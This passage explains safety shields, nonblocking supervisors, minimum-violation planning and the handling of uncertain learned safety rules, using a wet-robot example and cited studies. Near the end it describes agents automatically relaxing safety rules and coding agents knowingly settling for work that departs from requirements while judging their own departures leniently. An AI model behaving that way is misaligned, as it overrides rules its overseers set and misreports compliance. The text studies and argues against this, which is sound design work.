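Shields that limit the probability of a violation need this check if they use a fixed limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute for each action a the lowest probability v(a) of a later violation, assuming the best choices afterwards. Their shield permits a when

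δ · v(a) ≤ the smallest v among the available actions,

where δ is between 0 and 1. The safest action always meets this condition, so the shield creates no deadlocks. Suppose three actions carry risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits the first two, whereas a fixed limit of 0.1 would block all three. The price is that the relative shield has just permitted actions with risks of 20% and 30%.

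An agent that never deadlocks may still fail to finish its task. In one experiment by Jansen and colleagues, an agent played Pac-Man against four ghosts in a 27-by-25 maze. The shield raised its average training score from about −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without it. The researchers explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield with a ten-step horizon can't prevent encirclement for long enough to finish a game. On a 9-by-7 maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%.

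A designer can also rule out deadlock by adding an action that is always allowed. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives every state a HALT action. Its algorithm starts with every action permitted and removes actions until the certified risk falls below a budget. It first tries removals that keep the goal reachable, and uses others only if none of those reduces the risk. A route to the goal survived in the paper's 7-by-7 grid example, but in general the method guarantees only the absence of deadlock.

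Lost tasks are harder to notice because they pass the first test. Suppose the map still has no dryer, but a dry footbridge now links S directly to C. The robot can charge in one move, so the task is achievable. The shield also permits a step from S into the water, since getting wet breaks no rule. After that step the robot stays wet, and the shield blocks both the footbridge and the way through J. The robot can reach six safe states on this map, but it can charge only from the three in which it is dry. An agent that explores at random will eventually step into the water, and someone will have to dry it by hand.

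A designer can test for this failure by checking whether every state the agent can reach under the shield lies in R. If the starting state is in R but another reachable state is not, the agent can lose the task. If the designer wants success with probability one, the test uses the final Y instead of R.

### Nonblocking supervisors

Control engineers had a formal treatment of this problem decades before shields for learning agents. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham survey a theory they had begun a few years earlier for systems such as factories and communication networks. They model the controlled system, called the plant, as an automaton that generates events. A supervisor observes these events and can disable controllable ones, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown.

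The plant's marked states are those in which a task is complete. Let L be the set of event sequences that can occur under supervision and Lₘ the set of those that end in a marked state. The supervised system is nonblocking if every sequence in L is a prefix of some sequence in Lₘ, so that the system can still complete a task however far it has run. This one condition rules out deadlocks before completion, blocked tasks and lost tasks.

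Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way or two-way and lets through only the cat or only the mouse. The supervisor can shut every door except one, which is for the cat. The animals must never share a room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms, room 2 for the cat and room 4 for the mouse.

The second requirement matters when the cat is in room 0 and the mouse is in room 3. No rule has been broken, because they are in different rooms. But the mouse's only exit leads to the cat's room. The cat has two exits, one to the mouse's room and one to room 1, where the door that nobody can shut also opens into the mouse's room. A supervisor has to keep all three exits shut, so neither animal can ever get home. A supervisor that only prevented collisions would allow this position. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor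 prevents it by confining the mouse to room 4 whenever the cat leaves room 2.

The standard algorithm for synthesising a nonblocking supervisor closely resembles the construction of a shield. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) summarises the steps. The designer forms the product of the plant and the specification, marks the pairs in which both components are in a marked state, and disables controllable events so that marked pairs always stay reachable. A safety shield leaves out the marking. On the footbridge map, the shield permits steps into the water that a nonblocking supervisor would block.

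Requiring that the agent can always still finish also has a mathematical advantage over requiring that it will finish. If two supervisors are safe and nonblocking, a supervisor that allows every sequence either one allows is also safe and nonblocking, because each sequence keeps the completion it had before. A unique least restrictive supervisor therefore exists whenever any suitable one does. If the agent must finish, there is in general no such supervisor, because any limit on how long it may wander can be made a little longer. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) makes the same distinction between nonblocking, which means that the system can reach a marked state, and liveness, which means that it will keep returning to one.

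For systems that run forever, a controller can satisfy even a specification with a liveness goal in an unintended way. For example, an engineer might require that if the dryer door opens again and again, the robot charges again and again. A controller could satisfy this by keeping the door shut. Majumdar and Schmuck explain that supervisory control excludes such solutions by requiring every finite history to have a continuation in which the assumption about the plant holds. A single run is not enough to check whether a supervisor meets this requirement, because it depends on which continuations were available, not just on the one that occurred.

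Unlike a safety shield, a nonblocking supervisor depends on the marked states, so it must be recomputed for each goal. It also forbids safe actions that could make the task impossible to complete, and a user who later changes the goal may not want that restriction. Ramadge and Wonham also show that two nonblocking supervisors can block when enforced together. Some recent work builds the goal into the shield. For example, *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses specifications that include liveness requirements.

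### Finding which component blocks the task

When a task is blocked, the designer can change one input at a time and rerun the safety computation and the search for the goal. The first change is to drop every rule. If the goal is still out of reach, the cause is the map or the robot's abilities rather than the safety rule. The table compares the map that has no dryer to the earlier map where a robot heading from J to the dryer sometimes slides into the charger.

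| Change before rerunning | No dryer | Slippery floor at J |
|---|---|---|
| None | blocked | blocked |
| Drop the wet-robot rule | achievable | achievable |
| Label J as a dryer | achievable | achievable |
| Assume that no move slips | blocked | achievable |

The last row separates the two cases. On the slippery map, the pessimistic model is part of the cause, and measuring how often the robot slides could resolve the problem. To allow the move to the dryer, the designer has to recompute the winning region without the slide. Weakening the progress test from "whatever the environment does" to "some run succeeds" isn't enough, because the shield has already blocked that move and the search never considers it.

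A change that makes the task achievable is only a possible explanation of why it was impossible. Labelling J as a dryer is the right repair if J has a warm-air vent that nobody recorded. If J has no vent, the robot could go to the charger while still wet, so someone has to inspect J before accepting the new label. Dropping a rule is also only a diagnostic step, and whether to relax the rule in operation is a separate decision.

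Several rules may block a task only in combination. If the original map also had a rule that the robot must never enter D, each rule alone would leave the task achievable, but together they would block it. The designer can find the combination without trying every subset, because removing a rule never makes a task harder. Starting with all the rules, the designer takes each in turn and discards it if the task stays blocked without it. The remaining rules together block the task, but would no longer do so if any one of them were dropped. For ten rules this takes ten reruns, compared with 1,024 for all subsets. If a different combination also blocks the task, the designer will find it by repairing the first and running the test again.

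### False alarms and missed blockages

Errors in the model can make the test wrong, and a coarse model can raise a false alarm. Suppose an engineer saves memory by merging J and C into one cell called "hall", and labels the whole hall as a charger as a precaution. A wet robot may no longer enter the hall, so it can't get to the dryer beyond it, and the test reports a blocked task, even though in the building the robot could walk past the charger without touching it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that approximations used to make large environments manageable can make a shield over-restrictive in this way. The shield will stop the robot at the hall until the engineer splits the cell and recomputes the shield.

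Blockages are missed when the model is too optimistic about progress, which can happen even if it is cautious about safety. Extra possibilities in the model don't weaken the safety proof, but they can create a route to the goal that doesn't exist in reality. If the dryer door sometimes jams in the model and the real door is welded shut, the safety guarantee still holds, because a jam is one of the modeled outcomes. But the tests for "some run" and "probability one" both wrongly show that the robot can charge, when it never will. Only the test for success whatever the environment does avoids this error, because it requires the robot to succeed even if the favorable outcomes never occur.

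A model can also leave out something that the task needs and the safety rule doesn't mention. If the robot's battery lasts for only four of the five moves on the original map's permitted route, it stops at J, dry but one move from the charger. Adding the battery level to the state would reveal this before the robot sets out, but it would also multiply the number of product states by the number of battery levels.

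## Planning methods for responding when no permitted plan exists

If a search of the product finds no permitted behaviour that reaches the charger, the robot can refuse the task or ask a person what to do. Alternatively, someone can change the goal, change the building or relax the rule. Each response assumes that a different person has the authority to decide. A designer can settle who decides without noticing, by choosing which requirement the planner treats as fixed.

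### Five responses and who decides

Refusing leaves every decision with people. It assumes only that waiting is safe, which is true of a robot in a corridor but not of a car in a fast lane. A refusal is more useful if it identifies the conflict, as the planner in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) does. In the paper's example, one part of a mission required the agent to be in two regions at once, which was physically impossible. The planner found that no state allowed the mission to succeed and identified that part as the only cause. A language model then explained the problem to the human partner.

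*LTLGuard* (2026) gives users an unsatisfiable core, a small set of requirements that contradict each other. The wet robot's goal and its rule conflict only on a map without a dryer, so a check has to include the map as well as the wording of the requirements to find the problem.

Asking a person works only if someone with authority over the rule can answer in time and understands the question. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a loop in which software translates a person's request into a formula, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and lets the person accept or revise it. Acceptance doesn't prove that the formula matches the person's intent, because the person judges only the paraphrase. The same problem arises with exceptions, since someone who says yes to "May I take the short route to the charger?" has not agreed to let the robot charge while wet.

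Changing the goal is a decision for whoever set the task. The safety rule stays intact, so the likely downside is wasted or incomplete work. Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*, give the example of a robot that must collect data from three regions and upload it at two stations. If an obstacle cuts off the second station, the user would still like the data from the first two regions. The agent in *One Subgoal at a Time* gives up on a subgoal after a time limit and switches to another that its instructions already allow. The person who set the task has therefore approved the alternatives in advance, but the agent can't tell from the time limit whether a subgoal is impossible or just slow.

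Changing the environment is up to whoever controls the building. The designer can rerun the search with a dryer in each cell in turn to see where one would help. A dryer at J would work, as the earlier diagnosis showed, but one at S wouldn't, because the robot would have to cross the water again after drying off. A dryer at W or C would create a label that the automaton's table doesn't cover. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) cites algorithms for a related search that repairs a model until it satisfies the specification. The repair is only useful if someone then changes the building to match the repaired model.

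Relaxing the rule assumes that the planner, or the engineer who set its costs, may decide which rules to break and when.

### Minimum-violation planning

If a stalled vehicle blocks a car's lane, the car may have to cross the centre line to get past. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 survey, argues that no system can generally guarantee every rule under all conditions, so designers need a formal way to justify violations. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues keep the destination fixed and look for the route that breaks the rules least.

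They measure violations by asking how much of a run someone would have to erase to make the rest comply. For a single rule, the level of unsafety is

λ = (the rule's weight) × (the shortest total duration of steps whose removal makes the run satisfy the rule).

The designer also sorts the rules into priority classes. Adding up λ within each class gives a list of numbers for each run. The planner compares these lists lexicographically, using later entries only to break ties. A run with (0, 5, 90) is better than one with (1, 0, 0) because its first entry is lower.

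The algorithm works as follows:

1. Turn each rule into an automaton, with a weight and a priority class.
2. Add transitions that let the automaton skip a label that would break the rule, at a cost equal to the rule's weight.
3. Run all the automata side by side, so that each combined transition has a list of costs with one entry per class.
4. Pair the combined automaton with the map and multiply each cost by the duration of the move. The result is the weighted product.
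5. Find the path to the goal with the lexicographically lowest total cost, and break ties by travel time.

On a small map, a standard shortest-path algorithm can carry out the last step. For a car moving through continuous space, Reyes Castro and colleagues sample positions at random and extend the product as they go. They prove that the plan converges to the best one as the number of samples grows.

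Their simulated car had to keep off the sidewalk (first class) and not cross solid centre lines (second class). The third class had two rules, driving in the correct direction (weight 1) and not crossing dotted lines (weight 10). The ranking left out collisions because the planner rejected every path through an obstacle. An early plan had a level of unsafety of (0, 2, 48.1), so it crossed a solid line twice. With more computing time, the planner found one with (0, 1, 25.17), which crossed only once. The researchers also ran the algorithm on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore, and the cart used the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car.

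A planner that stops early can therefore break rules unnecessarily. In a scenario without the solid-line rule, the third entry fell from 28.3 after 60 seconds of computing to 1.6 after 120 seconds, though the later route was much longer. A car that set off after the first minute would have spent far more time on the wrong side of the road than necessary.

The method also assumes that the car can reach the goal if it ignores the ranked rules, and it always returns a plan, no matter how many of those rules the plan breaks.

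Erasing steps causes a further problem for rules with memory. The road rules in these experiments concern single moments or single crossings, so each violation appears where it happens, but the wet-robot rule depends on the past. Suppose the robot on the map without a dryer has to charge ten times. Erasing its one step in the water makes the rest of the run comply, so the level of unsafety is the same whether it charges once or ten times. If crossing the water takes ten seconds and each charge takes an hour, ten hours of wet charging count as a ten-second violation. A designer can avoid this by adding only one extra transition, which keeps the automaton in "wet" when it reads {charger} and adds a penalty each time the planner uses it.

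### Relaxed products with hard and soft rules

*Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2020) divides the requirements into a hard part, which the robot must always satisfy, and a soft part, which it may violate at a cost. In an ordinary product, the automaton can make only the transition that matches the real label. The relaxed product also includes every transition that some other label would allow. The violation cost v is the smallest number of propositions whose truth values would have to change for the real label to allow the transition.

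The weight of each step is

h + ω + β · v,

where h is infinite if the step breaks the hard part and 0 otherwise, ω is the distance travelled, and β sets the price of a violation. Any accepted path with a finite total weight therefore satisfies the hard part.

In Cai and colleagues' simulation, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid had a hard requirement to avoid obstacles and a soft requirement to visit a base, a survey point, a reporting station and a supply station repeatedly, in that order. The automaton for this task had 28 states, so the relaxed product had 2,800 and took 4.7 seconds to set up. With β = 500, the robot ran for 200 steps, each taking 1 to 3 seconds to compute. After step 100 the survey points disappeared, which made the full task impossible. The planner relaxed the visiting order, and the robot continued on a revised route. This is a single simulated scenario, and the method assumes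 that the hard requirement can always be met. On a 50-by-50 grid, the average computing time per step rose from 1.7 to 6.1 seconds.

Here safety is a hard constraint and the task can be relaxed, which is the reverse of the driving example. The same mathematics applies in both cases, so the choice is up to whoever classifies the requirements as hard or soft.

### What the weight decides

To relax the wet-robot rule, the designer treats it as a soft constraint and the goal as a hard one. Each move costs 1, and the run must end at C without the automaton in "violated". On the map without a dryer, the robot moves from S to W and then to J with no violation cost. At C, the real label, {charger}, would take the automaton from "wet" to "violated". An empty label would keep it in "wet", and the two labels differ by one proposition, so v = 1. The relaxed product returns S–W–J–C, with three moves,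 one violation and a total cost of 3 + β.

On the original map, the five-move route through the dryer costs 5 and breaks no rule. The table shows what the planner does on both maps. In the last column, the designer has added the option of refusing at a cost of 100.

| β | Dryer on the map | No dryer | No dryer, refusing costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charges wet (cost 4) | charges wet (cost 4) | charges wet (cost 4) |
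| 50 | dries off first (cost 5) | charges wet (cost 53) | charges wet (cost 53) |
| 500 | dries off first (cost 5) | charges wet (cost 503) | refuses (cost 100) |
| infinite | dries off first (cost 5) | finds no plan | refuses (cost 100) |

If β is below 2, the robot breaks the rule to save two moves, even though it could dry off first. Above 2, it breaks the rule only when it has no other way to reach the charger. On the map without a dryer, every plan that reaches the charger breaks the rule, so raising β further changes nothing as long as it stays finite. Even a β of a million does not make the rule a hard constraint there, and the robot still charges while wet.

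For the weight β to determine whether the robot relaxes the rule or refuses the task, the designer has to set a penalty K for leaving the task undone. The robot then breaks the rule when 3 + β < K, so with K = 100 it does so when β is below 97. Choosing β and K means deciding how bad a wet charge is compared with an uncharged robot.

### Ranked, listed and revised exceptions

A designer may want the planner never to break an important soft rule to keep several minor ones. Rahmani and O'Kane (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, ensure this with a single number, the total penalty for broken rules. If n soft rules are ranked from most to least important, breaking rule i adds a penalty of nⁿ⁻ⁱ. For three rules the penalties are 9, 3 and 1, so breaking the second and third together adds 4, which is less than the 9 for breaking the first.

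Kamale and colleagues instead let the user list the permitted changes and their penalties. Their product has three parts, which track the robot's position, its progress on the task and the changes it has made. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) applies the same idea to a robot sent to a supermarket for bread and ice cream. If it can't get them there, it may buy the bread at a local bakery (penalty 5), buy the ice cream at the nearest shop (penalty 7), or leave out the ice cream (penalty 12). The list doesn't allow it to leave out the bread, so if neither the supermarket nor the bakery has any, the planner has no permitted alternative and the robot has to come back to the user. For a safety rule, this is a better default than a general penalty for violations, because the robot can use only exceptions that someone has considered.

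Other methods revise the specification. Rahmani and O'Kane review two earlier examples. Fainekos's method identifies why planning failed and how to change the formula so that a plan exists. Kim and colleagues look for the closest specification that the system can satisfy, a problem they prove to be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. *INPROVF*, from 2025, uses language models to repair robot controllers after the environment violates the controllers' assumptions. A revision made for one task may carry over to tasks that don't need it. If a designer loosens the wet-robot rule for a building with no dryer and then reuses the automaton elsewhere, robots may charge while wet even in buildings with dryers.

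Two papers from 2026 use signal temporal logic, which describes real-valued signals over time and can measure how far a run falls short of a rule. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, hard rules stay strict, and the planner finds the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable rules that makes a plan possible. Several plans can share that minimum while relaxing different rules, so minimizing the total doesn't determine which rules to relax.

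*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) separates finding a violating plan from permitting it. An ordinary planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it fails, a second planner proposes the plan with the least serious violation. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve this plan, because the violation is intentional.

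Learning-based versions handle environments whose dynamics the planner doesn't know. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) extends the relaxed product to uncertain motion and labels. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) trains simulated cars and quadrotors on tasks that include a region surrounded by obstacles. With the obstacles removed, the same method satisfied the whole task. Both papers call a task feasible if some policy has a nonzero chance of completing it, so even a task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success counts as feasible.

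### Whether a blocked task shows that the rule is too broad

A rule learned from people can forbid more than they meant. Suppose everyone who demonstrated the wet-robot rule used a dryer because one was always nearby. An hour in warm air might have been just as good, but nobody demonstrated it, so in the learned automaton only a dryer can make the robot dry. On a map without a dryer, this automaton blocks a task that the intended rule would allow. However, a blocked task does not by itself show that the learned rule is too broad.

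How strong this evidence is depends on what the person who set the task knew. Suppose that 20% of learned rules are too broad, and that a rule of this kind blocks 40% of new tasks. If the person knew the map and the rule, and believed that the robot could do the task within the rule, a correct rule would block it only if the person had made a mistake, say 5% of the time. The probability that the rule is too broad is then

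(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

If the person never thought about the rule, a correct rule might block the task 30% of the time. The same calculation then gives 25%, barely above the original 20%. These percentages are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values. A blocked task is informative only to the extent that a correct rule was unlikely to block it.

The argument fails when the task really does conflict with the rule, because the rule is then serving its intended purpose. For example, someone may have taken the dryer away overnight without telling the person who set the task, or that person may want the robot charged and not care how.

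Even when a well-informed person is surprised, the error could be in the map rather than the rule, as with the unrecorded vent at J. If the rule is too broad, the blocked task doesn't show how to narrow it. Letting the robot charge after an hour in warm air or letting it charge while soaking wet would each fix the example above. Someone who knows why the rule exists has to choose between these changes.

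### Why a rule learned from oversight needs more caution

The shopper who would rather go without ice cream than pay too much for the trip has stated the penalty and will bear the loss. Feedback about a safety rule usually doesn't include a penalty. Demonstrations in which robots always visit the dryer show that people avoid wet charging, but not whether a wet charge is as bad as a minute's delay or could start a fire. An engineer who gives the learned rule a finite β adds a judgement that the people who taught the rule didn't make.

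Automatic relaxation removes a safety rule when it conflicts with the goal, which is when the rule matters most. It also makes omissions from the map dangerous. If the map omits a dryer that exists, a robot with a soft rule charges while wet when it could have dried off first, whereas a robot with a hard rule only refuses a task it could have done.

The agent's own actions can also create the exception. On the earlier map with a footbridge but no dryer, a robot that has stepped into the water has no permitted route left, so the planner proposes charging while wet as the smallest violation. An outsider could cause the same exception by hiding the dryer. *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2018) studies planning against such an adversary. Its controller gives up less important tasks to preserve the most important ones, but an attacker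 may still be able to make the system give up a lower-ranked task.

Asking the agent to review its own exceptions is a weak safeguard. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) studies coding agents that knowingly settle for work that departs from the written requirements. An agent that has accepted a departure can accept it again, because it judges the choice by the same premises. The paper's method therefore makes the agent recheck every choice it has reported against the requirements, instead of asking it which choices were mistakes. The agent still makes the final decision. This may be tolerable for code that someone will review later, but it is much less so for a robot about to recharge its battery.

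For a learned safety rule, refusing and reporting is the better default, and relaxing the rule should require approval from someone with authority over it. The person who set the task may not have that authority, and has a reason to want the task done. The case for approving exceptions in advance is strongest when stopping is dangerous and nobody could respond in time, as with a car stuck in traffic.

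An approved exception can also be limited to one use. The designer adds a marker to the automaton's state that is either "granted", "in use" or "spent". While the marker is "granted", a wet robot may enter the charger, which changes the marker to "in use". When the robot leaves, the marker changes to "spent", and entering the charger wet counts as a violation again. Once the designer recomputes the winning region, the shield allows one wet charge and blocks the next.

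## Probabilistic models of a safety rule that is only partly known

A shield that enforces one learned automaton relies on that automaton matching the rule people meant, but their feedback usually fits several rules. Suppose people accepted ten runs in which a robot stayed on dry floor and rejected one in which it went through water and charged while still wet. The rules "dry off before charging" and "never enter water" both fit all eleven judgements. A run in which the robot gets wet, dries off and then charges would distinguish them, but the feedback doesn't include one.

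*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) calls constraint learning an "ill-posed inverse problem" because many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Its robot therefore plans with a probability distribution over constraints. A designer can do the same with automata by listing candidates and weighting each by the probability that it is the intended rule. Whichever algorithm proposes the candidates, Bayes' rule makes each weight proportional to the candidate's prior probability times the probability of the feedback if that candidate were the intended rule.

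Allowing for faulty recordings makes the list of candidate rules longer. If a sensor missed the dryer in an accepted run, the recording shows a robot charging while wet, which would wrongly rule out "dry before charging". Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, assume that each recording contains at most k wrong truth values. They group each recording with every sequence that differs from it in at most k values, then look for a formula that fits at least one sequence in all but a small share of the groups. With three propositions, six steps and k = 1, a group has 19 members: the recording and 18 versions with one value flipped.

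Fahim and colleagues' algorithm returns one short formula and does not indicate how many others would also have fit. In one set of four tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of them, the algorithm learned that the air conditioning may be on only while the room is occupied, which reverses the implication. A shield built on that formula would prevent anyone from cooling an empty room and would never require cooling an occupied one. The algorithm recovered part of the temporal structure in five of six other formulas. Fahim and colleagues call these results preliminary.

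### Ways to enforce a weighted set

If exactly one candidate is the true rule, the probability that a run breaks the true rule is the total weight of the candidates it breaks. A designer can respond to this risk in four main ways:

- Enforce only the most probable candidate, and accept the risk that another one is the true rule.
- Enforce every candidate at once with one combined automaton, as for several known rules. If the true rule is on the list, the agent never breaks it.
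- Choose a limit δ and keep the total weight of the broken candidates at or below it.
- Put a cost on breaking the true rule and a cost on leaving the task undone, and choose the behaviour with the least expected regret. Regret is how much worse the agent does than it would have done if it had known the rule.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) enforces every candidate constraint at once, without using automata. It computes the set of policies that are safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, and proves that no larger set can be guaranteed safe from the same demonstrations. It also identifies policies that are certainly unsafe. The remaining policies are undecided, like the route through the dryer here.

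The designer can apply the limit δ in advance by discarding the lowest-weight candidates and enforcing the rest, as long as the remaining weights add up to at least 1 − δ. Alternatively, the product can record which candidates the run has already broken and count a state as violated once their total weight exceeds δ. A broken rule stays broken, so this is still a safety property and the fixpoint algorithm applies. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the first method makes the designer choose which of the two 0.2 candidates to discard, while the second lets the agent break either one, but not both, depending on which obstructs its task.

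### One move into the water

In this example, "dry before charging" has a weight of 0.8 and "never enter water" has a weight of 0.2. The robot again starts at S on the five-cell map, where the only link leads to W. Enforcing both candidates is equivalent to enforcing "never enter water", because a robot that never gets wet cannot charge while wet. The shield therefore blocks the move to W, so the robot can only stay at S and cannot complete the task.

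Enforcing only "dry before charging" gives the five-move route through the dryer. The first move is certain to break "never enter water", so the robot accepts a 0.2 chance of breaking the true rule, and nothing it does later can reduce that chance. A shield that limits this probability to δ blocks the move if δ is below 0.2 and permits it otherwise.

Let V be the penalty for breaking the true rule and K the smaller penalty for leaving the robot uncharged, and ignore the penalty for travel. Going through the dryer has an expected penalty of 0.2V, and refusing has a certain penalty of K. Regret subtracts the lowest achievable penalty under each rule from both options, so the option with the lower expected penalty also has the lower expected regret. The robot therefore goes when V is less than 5K. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, instead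 uses the largest regret the agent could have. On that criterion, going risks a regret of V − K and refusing risks K, so the robot goes only when V is less than 2K, whatever the weights are.

The robot could also ask, "May I go through water if I dry off before charging?" With K = 100 and V = 1,000, the costs are:

| Response | "Dry before charging" is the rule (0.8) | "Never enter water" is the rule (0.2) | Expected cost |
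|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the dryer | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0 | 100 | 20, plus the cost of asking |

Asking is the best choice if its penalty is less than 80. One correct answer identifies the true rule, because the answer is "yes" under one candidate and "no" under the other. A "no" leaves the task blocked, but the designer then knows that the intended rule blocks it. If the person answers wrongly one time in twenty, a "yes" raises the weight of "dry before charging" to 0.76/0.77, or about 0.987, and acting on that answer has a 1.3% chance of breaking the true rule.

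### Planning With Uncertain Specifications

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, worked out how to plan with a weighted set of LTL formulas. The formulas describe tasks, so they combine things to achieve with things to avoid. The belief P(φ) gives a probability to each formula φ on a finite list. Each formula scores a run +1 if the run satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't, and one of four criteria turns the scores into a reward:

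| Criterion | Reward for a run |
|---|---|
| Most likely | the score from the most probable formula |
| Maximum coverage | the sum of all the scores, unweighted |
| Minimum regret | the sum of P(φ) × score over all the formulas |
| Chance constrained | the same weighted sum, over only the most probable formulas, added until they total at least 1 − δ |

The criteria can lead to opposite behaviour. In one example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the agent from visiting a corner, and a third with probability 0.8 requires the visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two because it favours the larger number of formulas, while minimum regret satisfies the third because it is more probable. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when an algorithm has inferred the formulas from demonstrations.

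The chance-constrained criterion uses the parameter δ only to decide which formulas count towards the reward, so despite its name, it doesn't limit the probability of breaking the true rule. If the included formulas conflict, the agent gets the most reward by breaking some of them.

To plan with any of the criteria, PUnS compiles the belief into a single decision process:

1. Turn each formula into a machine whose states are the requirements still outstanding.
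2. Run all the machines side by side, and keep only the combinations that can occur.
3. Pay the reward when every machine has reached a final state.
4. Pair the combined machine with the environment, as in the product construction.

Suppose there are two candidate formulas. The first, with probability 0.3, requires visiting corner 1 and then corner 2. The second, with probability 0.7, requires only visiting corner 2. Both forbid visiting a third corner. Their machines have four and three states, but only five of the 12 combinations can occur. An agent that goes straight to corner 2 fails the first formula and completes the second, so the minimum-regret criterion gives it a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Visiting both corners in order gives a reward of 1. The resulting problem is an ordinary MDP, so standard reinforcement learning can solve it.

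Shah and colleagues tested this on setting a dinner table with eight objects. The only constraint on order was that the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that sequence, which leaves 6,720 valid orders. They used a belief inferred from 30 demonstrations because that number left the most uncertainty. The belief contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. They trained an agent in simulation under three of the criteria, then ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

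| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the combined machine | Robot runs with a violation | Simulated runs with a violation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

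The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, and the agent that relied on it broke the true rule in half of the simulated runs. Planning with just three formulas removed almost all the violations, even though the true formula was not among them. Presumably at least one of the three contained the missing constraint. Caution reduced variety, since the minimum-regret agent used fewer than a third of the valid orders. This matters little at a dinner table, where any valid order will do, but on a map with one route to the charger, an unnecessary constraint can block the task.

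### From uncertain tasks to uncertain safety rules

PUnS trains an agent to earn a reward rather than computing a winning region or blocking actions, and its reward doesn't work for pure safety rules. PUnS counts a formula as satisfied once only prohibitions remain. This makes sense for setting a dinner table, because the run ends when the table is set. But a pure safety rule contains only prohibitions, so it counts as satisfied before the robot has moved. If the only candidates are "dry before charging" and "never enter water", the agent gets the full reward for both at S.

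To build a shield from the same belief, the designer keeps the side-by-side automata and drops the rewards. No finite run can finish satisfying a safety rule, so the computation checks only for violations, and the goal has to come from the new task. Two task formulas conflict when no run satisfies both. Candidate safety rules rarely conflict this way, because a robot that stands still usually satisfies all of them. Their conflict appears only when the designer checks whether the robot can still reach the charger while obeying them all.

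The number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the number of candidate rules, as it can with several known rules. On a map of 10,000 cells, enforcing ten rules with two safe states each could take about 10 million product states. A shield that limits the total weight of broken candidates also has to track which ones are broken, so each candidate has a third state. Ten such candidates may need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 automaton states, or about 590 million product states.

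Related candidate rules need far fewer combined states than the product of their individual state counts. On the five-cell map, "dry before charging" has three states and "never enter water" has two, but only four of the six combinations can occur, because a robot can't be wet without having entered water. Even with only two states each, the 25 table-setting formulas would have more than 33 million combinations, but the compiled machine had 3,025 states, or 774,400 after pairing with the 256 states of the table.

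When an answer removes a candidate, the designer would normally have to recompute the shield. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) avoids recomputing it from scratch by preparing for a family of safety rules at design time. If the rule that turns out to apply belongs to this family, the dynamic shield maps it to a minimally interfering shield for that rule.

### Choosing what to ask

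Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, let a robot narrow its belief by performing a run and asking whether it was acceptable. The robot estimates the chance that a run is acceptable by adding up the probabilities of the formulas the run satisfies, and it performs the run whose chance is closest to 0.5. In the water example, a run over dry floor has a chance of 1 and a run that charges while wet has a chance of 0, so the robot would learn nothing by asking about either. It would choose the run that gets wet and dries off, which has a chance of 0.8.

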